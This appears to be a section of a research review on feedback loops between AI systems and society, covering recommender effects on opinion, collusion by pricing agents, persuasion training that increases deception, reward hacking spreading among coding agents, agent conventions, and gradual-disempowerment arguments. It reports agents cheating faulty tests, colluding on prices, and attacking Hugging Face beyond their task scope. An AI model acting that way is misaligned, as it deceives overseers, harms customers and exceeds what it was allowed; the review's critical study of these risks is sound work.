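These results have held up fairly well. Glickman and Sharot replicated the dot and image experiments. A related study, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, used simulated AI recommendations that either reinforced gender stereotypes or went against them. People's choices followed the recommendations in both directions, and did so again when the study was repeated with groups twice as large. An AI system can therefore reduce a bias the same way it can spread one.

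Glickman and Sharot did not determine how long the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people kept making an AI system's errors after it had stopped helping them. These experiments cover only parts of the loop. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says the full loop, in which AI systems make people's writing more alike and are then trained on it, has not been studied.

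### Switching a feed on and off

The best evidence on real political opinions comes from a study of a recommender system. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some got the algorithmic feed and others got the chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts in order of time. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as the effect of turning it off.

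| Change compared with users who kept their feed, in percentage points | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

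All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. Too little data doesn't fully explain the second result, because that part of the experiment had about three times as many people, and its margins of error exclude a reversal as large as the original shift in any of the three opinions. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

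The likely explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and users who turned it on began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts then also appear in the chronological feed. In a smaller sample, turning the algorithm on led to 60% more posts by conservative accounts in users' chronological feeds. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of what they read did not change.

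This also helps explain why an earlier experiment found no detectable effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Those users had already spent time with the algorithm, so the experiment measured the effect of turning it off, which did nothing on X either. Turning it on could still have changed their attitudes. It is also possible that Meta's algorithm never had such an effect, since X's algorithm favoured conservative posts and Meta's may not have leaned the same way. Gauthier and colleagues note that in another experiment, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation. That fits their explanation, because people who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow.

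Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment did not test this, because nobody in it turned the algorithm on and then off. Its two halves involved different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently from those who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but accept that differences in personality could explain part of the result. A trial that turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people would settle whether the effects persist.

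### From a lasting opinion to a locked-in objective

Even if such a trial found that people kept their new opinions, the hysteresis would be in what they think and might be easy to undo. A user can unfollow an account with one click, and the experiment did not test whether good counter-arguments would change people's minds. It also did not measure the other half of the loop, in which X's algorithm may learn from the accounts people start to follow.

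Locking in the algorithm's objective would take even more, because X's owner could change what the algorithm favours at any time, whatever its users believed. Their opinions would help lock in the objective only if they made that change harder. For instance, users might leave when the company corrected the ranking, or their clicks might train the next version to behave like the old one.

Every agent in the model by Qiu and colleagues is trying to find the truth, so the model contains no misaligned objective. But values may be easier to lock in than the agents' estimates of a number. Below the threshold, people in the model find the truth because they keep taking measurements that don't depend on the AI system. There may be no such measurement of whether population decline is welcome or what makes an essay good. People have only their experience of living with the answer, which can take years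 to gain, and AI systems may influence how they interpret it. The X experiment gives some reason to doubt that deeper commitments change so easily, because participants' opinions about the news changed but their party loyalty did not. However, seven weeks is a short time for party loyalty to change.

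## What happens when AI agents compete with and copy one another?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks largely on its own, such as setting a shop's prices or fixing a program. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, where each responds to what the others do. A group can settle on behaviour that no developer asked for and that its members rarely show when working alone. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, which vary widely in how closely they resemble a real market or office.

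### High prices without an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning algorithms compete as sellers in a simulated market. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating.

The sellers used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each seller kept a table estimating how much profit each possible price would bring, now and in later rounds, given the sellers' recent prices. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tried another, and updated its estimates based on the resulting profits.

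Suppose, with invented numbers, that two sellers each earn 10 a round at a high price and 5 a round at a low price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 that round and its rival earns 2. The rival then learns that matching the cut pays better than ignoring it (5 against 2), so both charge the low price for a while. If prices take three rounds to recover, the seller that cut first earns 16 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 31 over four rounds, when it would have earned 40 by holding the high price. Its estimate of what cutting earns drops below its estimate for holding, and it stops cutting.

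Calvano and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations, where a price cut led to a limited period of punishment and then a gradual return to high prices. The punishment is balancing feedback, but it harms customers by keeping prices high, much as low marks kept pupils using the essay layout.

Language models reach high prices faster. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Concern about price wars contributed to this, and the models may have picked up that concern from their training text rather than by trial and error. Seemingly innocuous phrases in the agents' instructions also affected prices substantially. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes such cases as autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning that nobody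 designed the algorithms to collude.

Collusion between AI agents can weaken when more of them compete or when they run on different algorithms. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose by 22% with two language-model agents that gave weight to future profits, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Agents that gave little weight to future profits priced competitively. Pairing language models with Q-learning algorithms also kept prices near the competitive level, because the Q-learning algorithms could not interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate. Real sellers use a mixture of software and human judgement, so collusion may be harder outside the laboratory, but it would become easier if most sellers bought their agents from the same few companies.

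Competition law mostly targets agreements between competitors, and these agents make none. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords were sharing private data through the software. That argument would not cover sellers whose agents learn separately from public prices. Inspecting the agents' instructions may not help much if harmless-looking phrases in them can raise prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that regulators can't verify how human executives reason either, so they look at conduct.

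A new competitor or a change of instructions might be enough to bring the prices down. But the sellers profit from the high prices, so pressure to lower them would probably have to come from outside.

### Winning over an audience

Sellers also compete through persuasion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version. The researchers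 instructed the model to stay truthful.

The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, found harmful content before and after training by the second method.

| Share of messages | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresented the product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Campaign statements with populist language | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
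| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The trained models also became slightly more persuasive. The largest gain was for Qwen's social media posts, which beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time.

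The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look larger and clearer than it was. The "188.6% more disinformation" is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The paper also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, or about one extra deceptive pitch in a thousand.

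The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by traits such as age and income instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation still rose. But on average, disinformation in campaign statements did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulation. But these people never received the products. One trained model made up the claim that a watch case was silicone, and a customer who bought the case could return it or write a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise made-up claims.

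The experiment also involved less competition than the paper's title suggests. Each model learned from an audience's choices between its own drafts, and no rival adapted to it, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate a race to the bottom, in which each side's deception pushes the other to deceive more. It shows that training for approval can make models somewhat more deceptive, and competition gives companies a reason to train them that way.

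### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that work together can pick up bad behaviour from one another, as Vaid found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to get round the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

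When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. In this report's terms, the stated goal was honest code, but the effective objective was to pass the tests.

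Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the check had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

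Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. None of the code carried a label, and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Cheating spread on only one of the two programming problems that Vaid tried in the networks. On the other, all 3,055 submissions were honest.

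The habit also faded when a new agent took over. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent continued from the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' parameters never changed, so a company could probably remove most of the cheating by starting again with new agents and an empty record. Cheating could last much longer if developers trained later models on the accepted code, but Vaid did not test this.

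Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The differences may depend on the task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Coding agents already read one another's work, so these experiments are closer to real use than most simulated markets. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) quotes reports about an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared their methods on an improvised message board. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack clearly unethical and refused to join.

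### Conventions and majorities

Groups of agents can also form habits that are neither good nor bad in themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if not. Each agent remembered only its last five turns, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group still settled on a single letter.

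Agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when they had no preference at the start. A preference appeared once they had mixed experiences to interpret. In a version with only the letters Q and M, one model's agents chose M 85% of the time after playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M. When those two rounds happened in the opposite order, they chose Q only 45% of the time. A developer who tested only agents without a history would have missed this preference.

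Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that group size also affects which word agents choose. Agents based on a Llama model leaned towards one word of a pair when tested alone, but groups of six or more favoured the other. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test on a small group may not predict what a large one will do.

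A committed minority can overturn a convention by always using the alternative. In a laboratory experiment with people, this took about 25% of the group. With language models, it took between 2% (one agent in a group of 48) and 67%, depending on the model and the convention. Groups of one model abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. The same basic process happens in people and agents, but the share needed in one is a poor predictor of the share needed in the other.

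De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, worked out when a majority can hold a group in a state that its members would not otherwise choose. An agent sees what everyone else thinks and picks one of two opinions, A or B. If *m* is the share holding A minus the share holding B, the probability that the agent picks A is close to

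½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The strength of conformity is β, and *h* is the agent's own leaning towards A.

With conformity β = 2 and a leaning toward A of *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group picks A 60% of the time, and support for A grows until nearly everyone holds it. But if only 10% hold A at the start, an agent picks it just 6% of the time, and support falls to about 4%. The tipping point between these outcomes is an initial support of about 40%. If *h* were above about 0.27 with the same conformity, nearly everyone would end up holding A from any starting point.

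The researchers measured both quantities for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60% of the pairs could trap groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B in this way, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. The researchers also demonstrated hysteresis on a question about gender. They added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after those agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

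De Marzo and colleagues overstate this result when they say that small numbers of adversarial agents can shift a group irreversibly. Thirty-five newcomers to a group of 50 is not a small number, and another set of stubborn agents could push the group back. The agents also had no memory and saw no arguments, only how many others held each opinion. "Misaligned" here means contrary to the group's usual leaning, and that leaning may not be what people want.

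### Agents that write and enforce their own rules

The result of a simulated market may depend as much on its trading rules as on its agents. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave the same artificial buyers and sellers five different sets of trading rules. They achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central market matched sealed bids, but only 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs.

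Which rules work best also depends on the model the agents run on. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) organised agents like seven historical governments. A design based on China's Tang dynasty, in which a reviewer can send plans back, was the best with one model, completing 88% of tasks, and the worst with another, completing 27%.

The agents in those two studies could not change their rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents that shared a fishery could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When there were enough fish for everyone, self-government raised the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When there were too few fish, it raised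 the share only from 0% to 2.5%.

Agents often proposed laws that would exile a member to save the group, but almost always voted them down. In a controlled test, an exile law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% when the removal came later and the preview showed no effect. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. The test shows that whoever designs the ballot can strongly influence which rules agents change. Rejecting exile is not clearly a failure, because Rehm counts a group as surviving even if it has expelled members. Groups that started with a shared reserve survived 27.5% of the time, nearly always with all five members.

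Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* studies whether agents could keep one another serving people without outside correction. Agents run 100 farms, each growing either barley or hops, so they must trade to make beer. They can send the beer to people or use it to expand. Each agent follows a written constitution, which it revises after every round, and new farms inherit the constitution of the farm that won them. Natural selection therefore favours agents that send less beer to people.

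Chassang compared four starting constitutions, running each ten times for 100 rounds.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Units of beer sent to people | Units of beer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuse to trade with agents that do not share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Also refuse agents that do not enforce these rules | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
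| Share and enforce less when others share less | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Enforcement slowed the decline in sharing but did not stop it. With each of the first three constitutions, the share going to people had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. Strict enforcement also wasted opportunities to trade, so adding the third rule hardly increased the amount people received.

A simple version of the model shows why strict enforcers tend to be replaced. Suppose they give away half their beer and trade only with one another, and a fraction *u* of the farms are selfish. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability *u* and keeps all its beer. An enforcer finds one with probability 1 − *u* and keeps half. Selfish farms grow faster when *u* is greater than (1 − *u*)/2, or more than a third of the population. Enforcers grow faster only when they make up more than two thirds. They can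 therefore outgrow a few selfish farms, but repeated random changes are more likely to shift the population towards selfishness than back.

The fourth constitution is meant to fix this by making enforcers less generous and less strict when they are losing. In the mathematical version, they stop sharing altogether until they regain a large enough majority, so people may get nothing in the meantime. In the simulation, they kept sharing some beer, but the total still declined.

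We can't infer from the simulation how fast real agents would drift, because Chassang replaced 40 farms every round and often overwrote parts of the constitutions at random, partly to speed things up. The approach also needs many independent producers, since a dominant one would not depend on trade with the rest. It assumes that agents can read one another's constitutions before they trade. A company has little reason to publish its pricing agent's instructions, and even if it did, its competitors would struggle to check that the agent followed them.

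## Would institutions still serve people if they depended on them less?

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people some influence over institutions even when nobody asks for their opinion. If AI systems took over most of this work, institutions could drift away from what people want without any person or AI system planning it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early version of this worry in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning helps people pursue measurable goals more than unmeasurable ones. A police force, for instance, can cut reported crime without making anyone safer. In his scenario, as AI systems get better at pursuing measurable goals, official figures keep improving while people understand less of what is going on, until they can no longer correct it. The essay also describes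 a more sudden scenario, in which some AI systems have learned to seek influence and a shock such as a war sets off failures that people can't contain.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) attributes the problem to the economy as a whole. Companies automate their management one after another, because those that do outcompete the rest. They come to trade mostly with each other, in a network Critch calls the production web. Nobody, including the companies' own boards, can steer it, and it grows until it uses up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Stopping one company would achieve little, since another would take its place.

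### Control through being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It assumes that today's economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though not automatically. People have *explicit control* over these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have *implicit control*, because the institutions depend on human work and judgement. A minister who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, and a company with a cruel policy needs staff who will carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because no society has ever been without it.

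Their next premise is that AI systems will replace people in these roles because they do the work better or more cheaply. In the economy, this means people earn less in wages. Unless they get money some other way, they also have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want.

Culture has so far needed human minds to create it and pass it on. An ideology that ruined everyone who held it would usually die out, or its followers would lose ground to groups with healthier habits. If AI systems produce most stories and arguments, and increasingly exchange them with one another, ideas that harm people could spread without this check.

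States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses software in place of clerks and soldiers loses less by ignoring its citizens. Politicians might still formally make the decisions, while AI systems draft and interpret the laws and advise politicians on which ones to pass.

The last part of the argument is that these changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying, and looser rules then allow more automation. The state comes to rely on the taxes those companies pay, so it has less reason to restrain them. People who spend their days with AI systems may come to see handing over decisions as normal, and vote accordingly. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over the institutions that shape their lives, even if no AI system ever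 seeks power.

This describes reinforcing feedback, but nobody has estimated how much a change grows or shrinks with each pass around the loop. The same links could keep a good situation stable. Voters with money and a free press can restrain companies, and prosperous companies can fund a state that protects voters. To show that the loop leads to disempowerment, one would need to know that automation's push towards it is stronger than these responses.

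### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

One objection is that institutions never served most people well. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most Americans disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. This conclusion is disputed. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the policies in the same data, and that each group won roughly half of the disagreements.

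Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim existing institutions are just, or that they fully satisfy anyone. Their argument only requires that institutions would serve people worse if they needed people less. That claim seems like the right one to argue about, but it isn't obviously true.

Depending on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for an institution to serve them. Slave plantations depended completely on the people they abused, while many countries look after severely disabled people who will never pay much tax or decide an election. Being needed probably helps people most when they can withhold what the institution needs, as workers do in a strike.

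The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the *rentier state*, which gets its income from natural resources and so needs little from its taxpayers. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend a lot on their citizens. But both are monarchies where citizens can't vote the government out. If they are a guide, people might lose their say in government long before their living standards fall.

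The statistical evidence on oil and democracy is mixed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil did harm democracy from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. This suggests that the effect of oil depends on who controls the new income and how strong a country's institutions are when it arrives. The evidence gives moderate support to the premise, though AI could reduce institutions' dependence on people much further than oil has, since oil states still need people to run their offices and armies.

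### Do companies need workers less than they used to?

If people's influence comes partly from their work, it matters whether that work is becoming less important. One common measure in the United States is the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) labour share, the share of nonfarm business income that goes to workers. The figures below all come from this series, as reported by Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Crosby (2026) in *A new low for American workers*, and Fortune (2026).

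| Quarter | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The last figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Phillips notes that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so well over half of the fall since 2000 happened before modern chatbots existed. GDN Online attributes the long decline to factors such as weaker unions and globalisation. AI may have contributed to the drop of about one point in 2026, when output was growing faster than wages, but one quarter of data is far too little to tell.

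The labour share is also an imperfect measure of dependence. It shows how companies divide their income, and if every worker stayed at home tomorrow, output would fall by far more than 52.8%. A steady share wouldn't be very reassuring either. As long as each product needs some human work that machines can't do, that work can stay well paid, and the share might then fall quickly once the last such tasks are automated. American companies plainly still need workers now. The premise is a forecast about what happens if AI systems can do nearly everything, and the 2026 figures neither confirm nor refute it.

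### Ownership, taxes and votes

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their wages and still keep their influence through ownership. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of computing power, since companies can quickly make more copies. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. People with money would then still influence culture, because they would be the ones paying for it.

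Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* gives a historical reason to doubt that owning capital would keep people in power. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held almost all the capital in most societies, but they lost their dominance once industry took off. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and owning land didn't guarantee a share of it.

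Suppose people's investments grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20% (both figures are invented). After 20 years, people are about 2.7 times as rich as before, but their share of the economy has fallen by 93%. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people could remain prosperous while losing any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Davidson would answer that people can have capable AI systems invest for them, so there is no reason for their returns to lag. This seems right for those who can invest in the fastest-growing companies. But ordinary Americans usually can't buy shares in a company until it goes public, and most people in the world own very little capital.

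Redistribution could help the rest. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing the use of AI, and argues that governments should pass the tax soon, before they lose the incentive to do so. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, suggests directing payments to people who lose their jobs. It describes the remaining problem as political, and argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

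Kulveit has replied that each of these answers relies on another system to keep people in control. The answer to worries about wages is that the state will redistribute. The answer to worries that a state without human taxpayers will stop responding to people is that democratic culture will hold it to account. The answer to worries about culture is that people will still have the money to shape it, or that the state will step in. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but AI would weaken all of these systems at the same time and for the same reason.

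The risk of losing every safeguard depends on how closely their failures are related. Suppose ownership, taxation and voting each have a 30% chance of failing, and any one of them would be enough. The chance that all three fail is less than 3% if they fail independently, but 30% if a single cause makes them all fail together. Kulveit makes a good case that the failures would be related, but nobody knows how closely, and the reply doesn't show that any particular safeguard would fail.

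Ownership seems to depend heavily on the state. Courts and police already protect people's savings, but a worker who loses those savings can still earn a living, whereas someone who lives on dividends or a state payment can't. Spending power is also a weak check on culture if culture changes what people want to buy, much as the AI system in Carroll and colleagues' example changed what Bob would approve of.

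Kulveit also doubts that formal powers will keep their force. The British tax authority, for example, still collects money in the King's name, but the King has no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. However, monarchs noticed that they were losing power and often resisted. Parliament's side fought and beheaded Charles I, and James II lost the throne when he tried to rule against Parliament's wishes. The example therefore doesn't fit well with a gradual loss that nobody notices. *Why do we need social singularity?* similarly criticizes gradual scenarios for neglecting social resistance.

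### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence in this way, but thinks a few would keep it. If the technical problem of alignment were solved, the leaders of the main states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers. These leaders would see the danger coming, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

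Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large organisations. The person nominally in charge of a state or corporation often serves it more than steers it, and the organisation's AI systems would probably serve its interests too. Leaders may also fail to make a deal because they can't agree on how to divide the gains. Or they may care more about the near future. A leader might happily accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI systems run things afterwards, and rivals would then feel pressure to accept similar terms.

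The two also use different standards of alignment. For Kulveit, an aligned AI system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. A system could meet that standard and serve a ministry faithfully but still serve citizens badly. Davidson expects aligned systems to be good enough to warn people and help them coordinate, and points out that handing decisions to AI may be good if it is wiser and less selfish than people.

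In Davidson's attempt at the most convincing version of the scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Slightly misaligned AI is profitable. The people who use it adopt beliefs that justify using it, such as that an AI system's own projects are as worthwhile as anyone's, and they prefer AI systems that don't dispute those beliefs. More cautious people keep some wealth, but their share shrinks because they start fewer companies. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, but moderate misalignment has to persist for years while very capable AI systems work to fix it. Davidson thinks that such a middle state may be unstable.

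The disagreement makes less difference to most people than it might seem, because an economy that serves a few dozen people has a misaligned objective from everyone else's point of view. The disagreement matters more for how hard the situation would be to reverse. A small group that stayed in control could in principle change its mind or lose a struggle for power. If nobody is in control, there may be no one left who could reverse the situation, particularly since AI-run institutions might last indefinitely.

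### When does dependence make AI systems helpful?

All these arguments rely on some connection between needing people and serving them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model of that connection in AI systems to study when natural selection would favour systems that help people, even if nobody designs them to.

The model's population consists of *instances*, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs a copy of an AI model. Instances that share heritable behaviour form a *lineage*, such as a company's family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting months to a year. Lineages that earn more resources have more instances in the next generation.

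In each generation, an instance either puts all its resources into growth or spends a fraction *c* of them on a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour aligned. Helping people makes them more numerous or capable, which may benefit AI systems in general. But every lineage gets that benefit, including those that didn't help, so it can't give the helpful ones an advantage.

Accidents can. With probability *p*, a generation brings a shock that hits every instance in a lineage at once, such as a fault in their shared software or a power shortage. People then restore some of the instances. They restore a helpful one with probability *s*, the *targeting accuracy*, and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage may also be able to restore some instances by itself. Let *R* be its own capacity for restoration divided by people's capacity. If people offer restoration but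 no other reward, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one whose share of helpful behaviour is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*R*/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is more than 1.

Lo and Zhao call the three terms the hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of helping as insurance, which is greater when shocks are common and helping takes few resources. Leakage is the value lost because people sometimes restore instances that never helped them. Substitution is the value lost because the lineage can partly recover without people.

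Suppose shocks occur in 2% of generations, helping uses 5% of an instance's resources, people target with 90% accuracy, and the lineage can't restore itself. The hedge is 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4, and leakage is 0.98 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.12. Subtracting leakage from the hedge gives the best share of helpful behaviour, about 0.28.

A mixture does best. The table shows three lineages over 100 generations with two shocks, assuming each restored instance has one successor.

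| Share of instances that help | Share surviving each shock | Growth given up in each normal generation | Final size compared with a lineage that never helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 1 |
| 28% | 32% | 1.4% | 2.6 times |
| 100% | 90% | 5% | 0.5 times |

The lineage that always helps survives shocks very well, but it loses more from growing slowly in the other 98 generations than it gains from surviving the shocks. The lineage that helps about a quarter of the time loses little growth and survives shocks more than three times as well as the one that never helps.

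If the lineage can restore itself at a fifth of people's capacity (*R* = 0.2), substitution subtracts another 0.98 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.245, and the best share falls to 0.03. The best share reaches zero when *R* is about 0.23, so the incentive to help can disappear while people's capacity for restoration is still more than four times the lineage's. Even with perfect targeting, the incentive would disappear once *R* reached about 0.41.

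Careless targeting has the same effect. With *R* = 0, the formula gives a positive share only if accuracy is above 0.775. Below that, a lineage would still rely on people to survive, but it would gain nothing by helping them. This corrects the idea of implicit control, because an institution that needs people has a reason to treat them well only if they respond differently when it treats them badly. Taxpayers who pay the same amount whatever the government does are like people who restore instances at random.

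### Losing the incentive, or paying for it

Lo and Zhao describe two ways in which *R* could rise. One is that a lineage might invest in its own recovery, for example in backup hardware it can run without people. In the example, each unit of resources used to help people yields 16 units of extra restoration in a shock (0.8 ÷ 0.05, if people's capacity is 1). Once a unit invested in self-restoration yields more than that, the fastest-growing lineages switch to it completely and stop helping people. The change is abrupt, so a long period of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it would continue.

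The AI population might also grow until people's help is spread too thinly. If *R* is 0.05 today and people's total capacity stays fixed, *R* reaches 0.23 when there are about four and a half times as many instances. This wouldn't happen if one repair, such as a software patch, could restore every copy at once. In this version, growth can permanently end helpful behaviour only if the AI population can keep growing without people.

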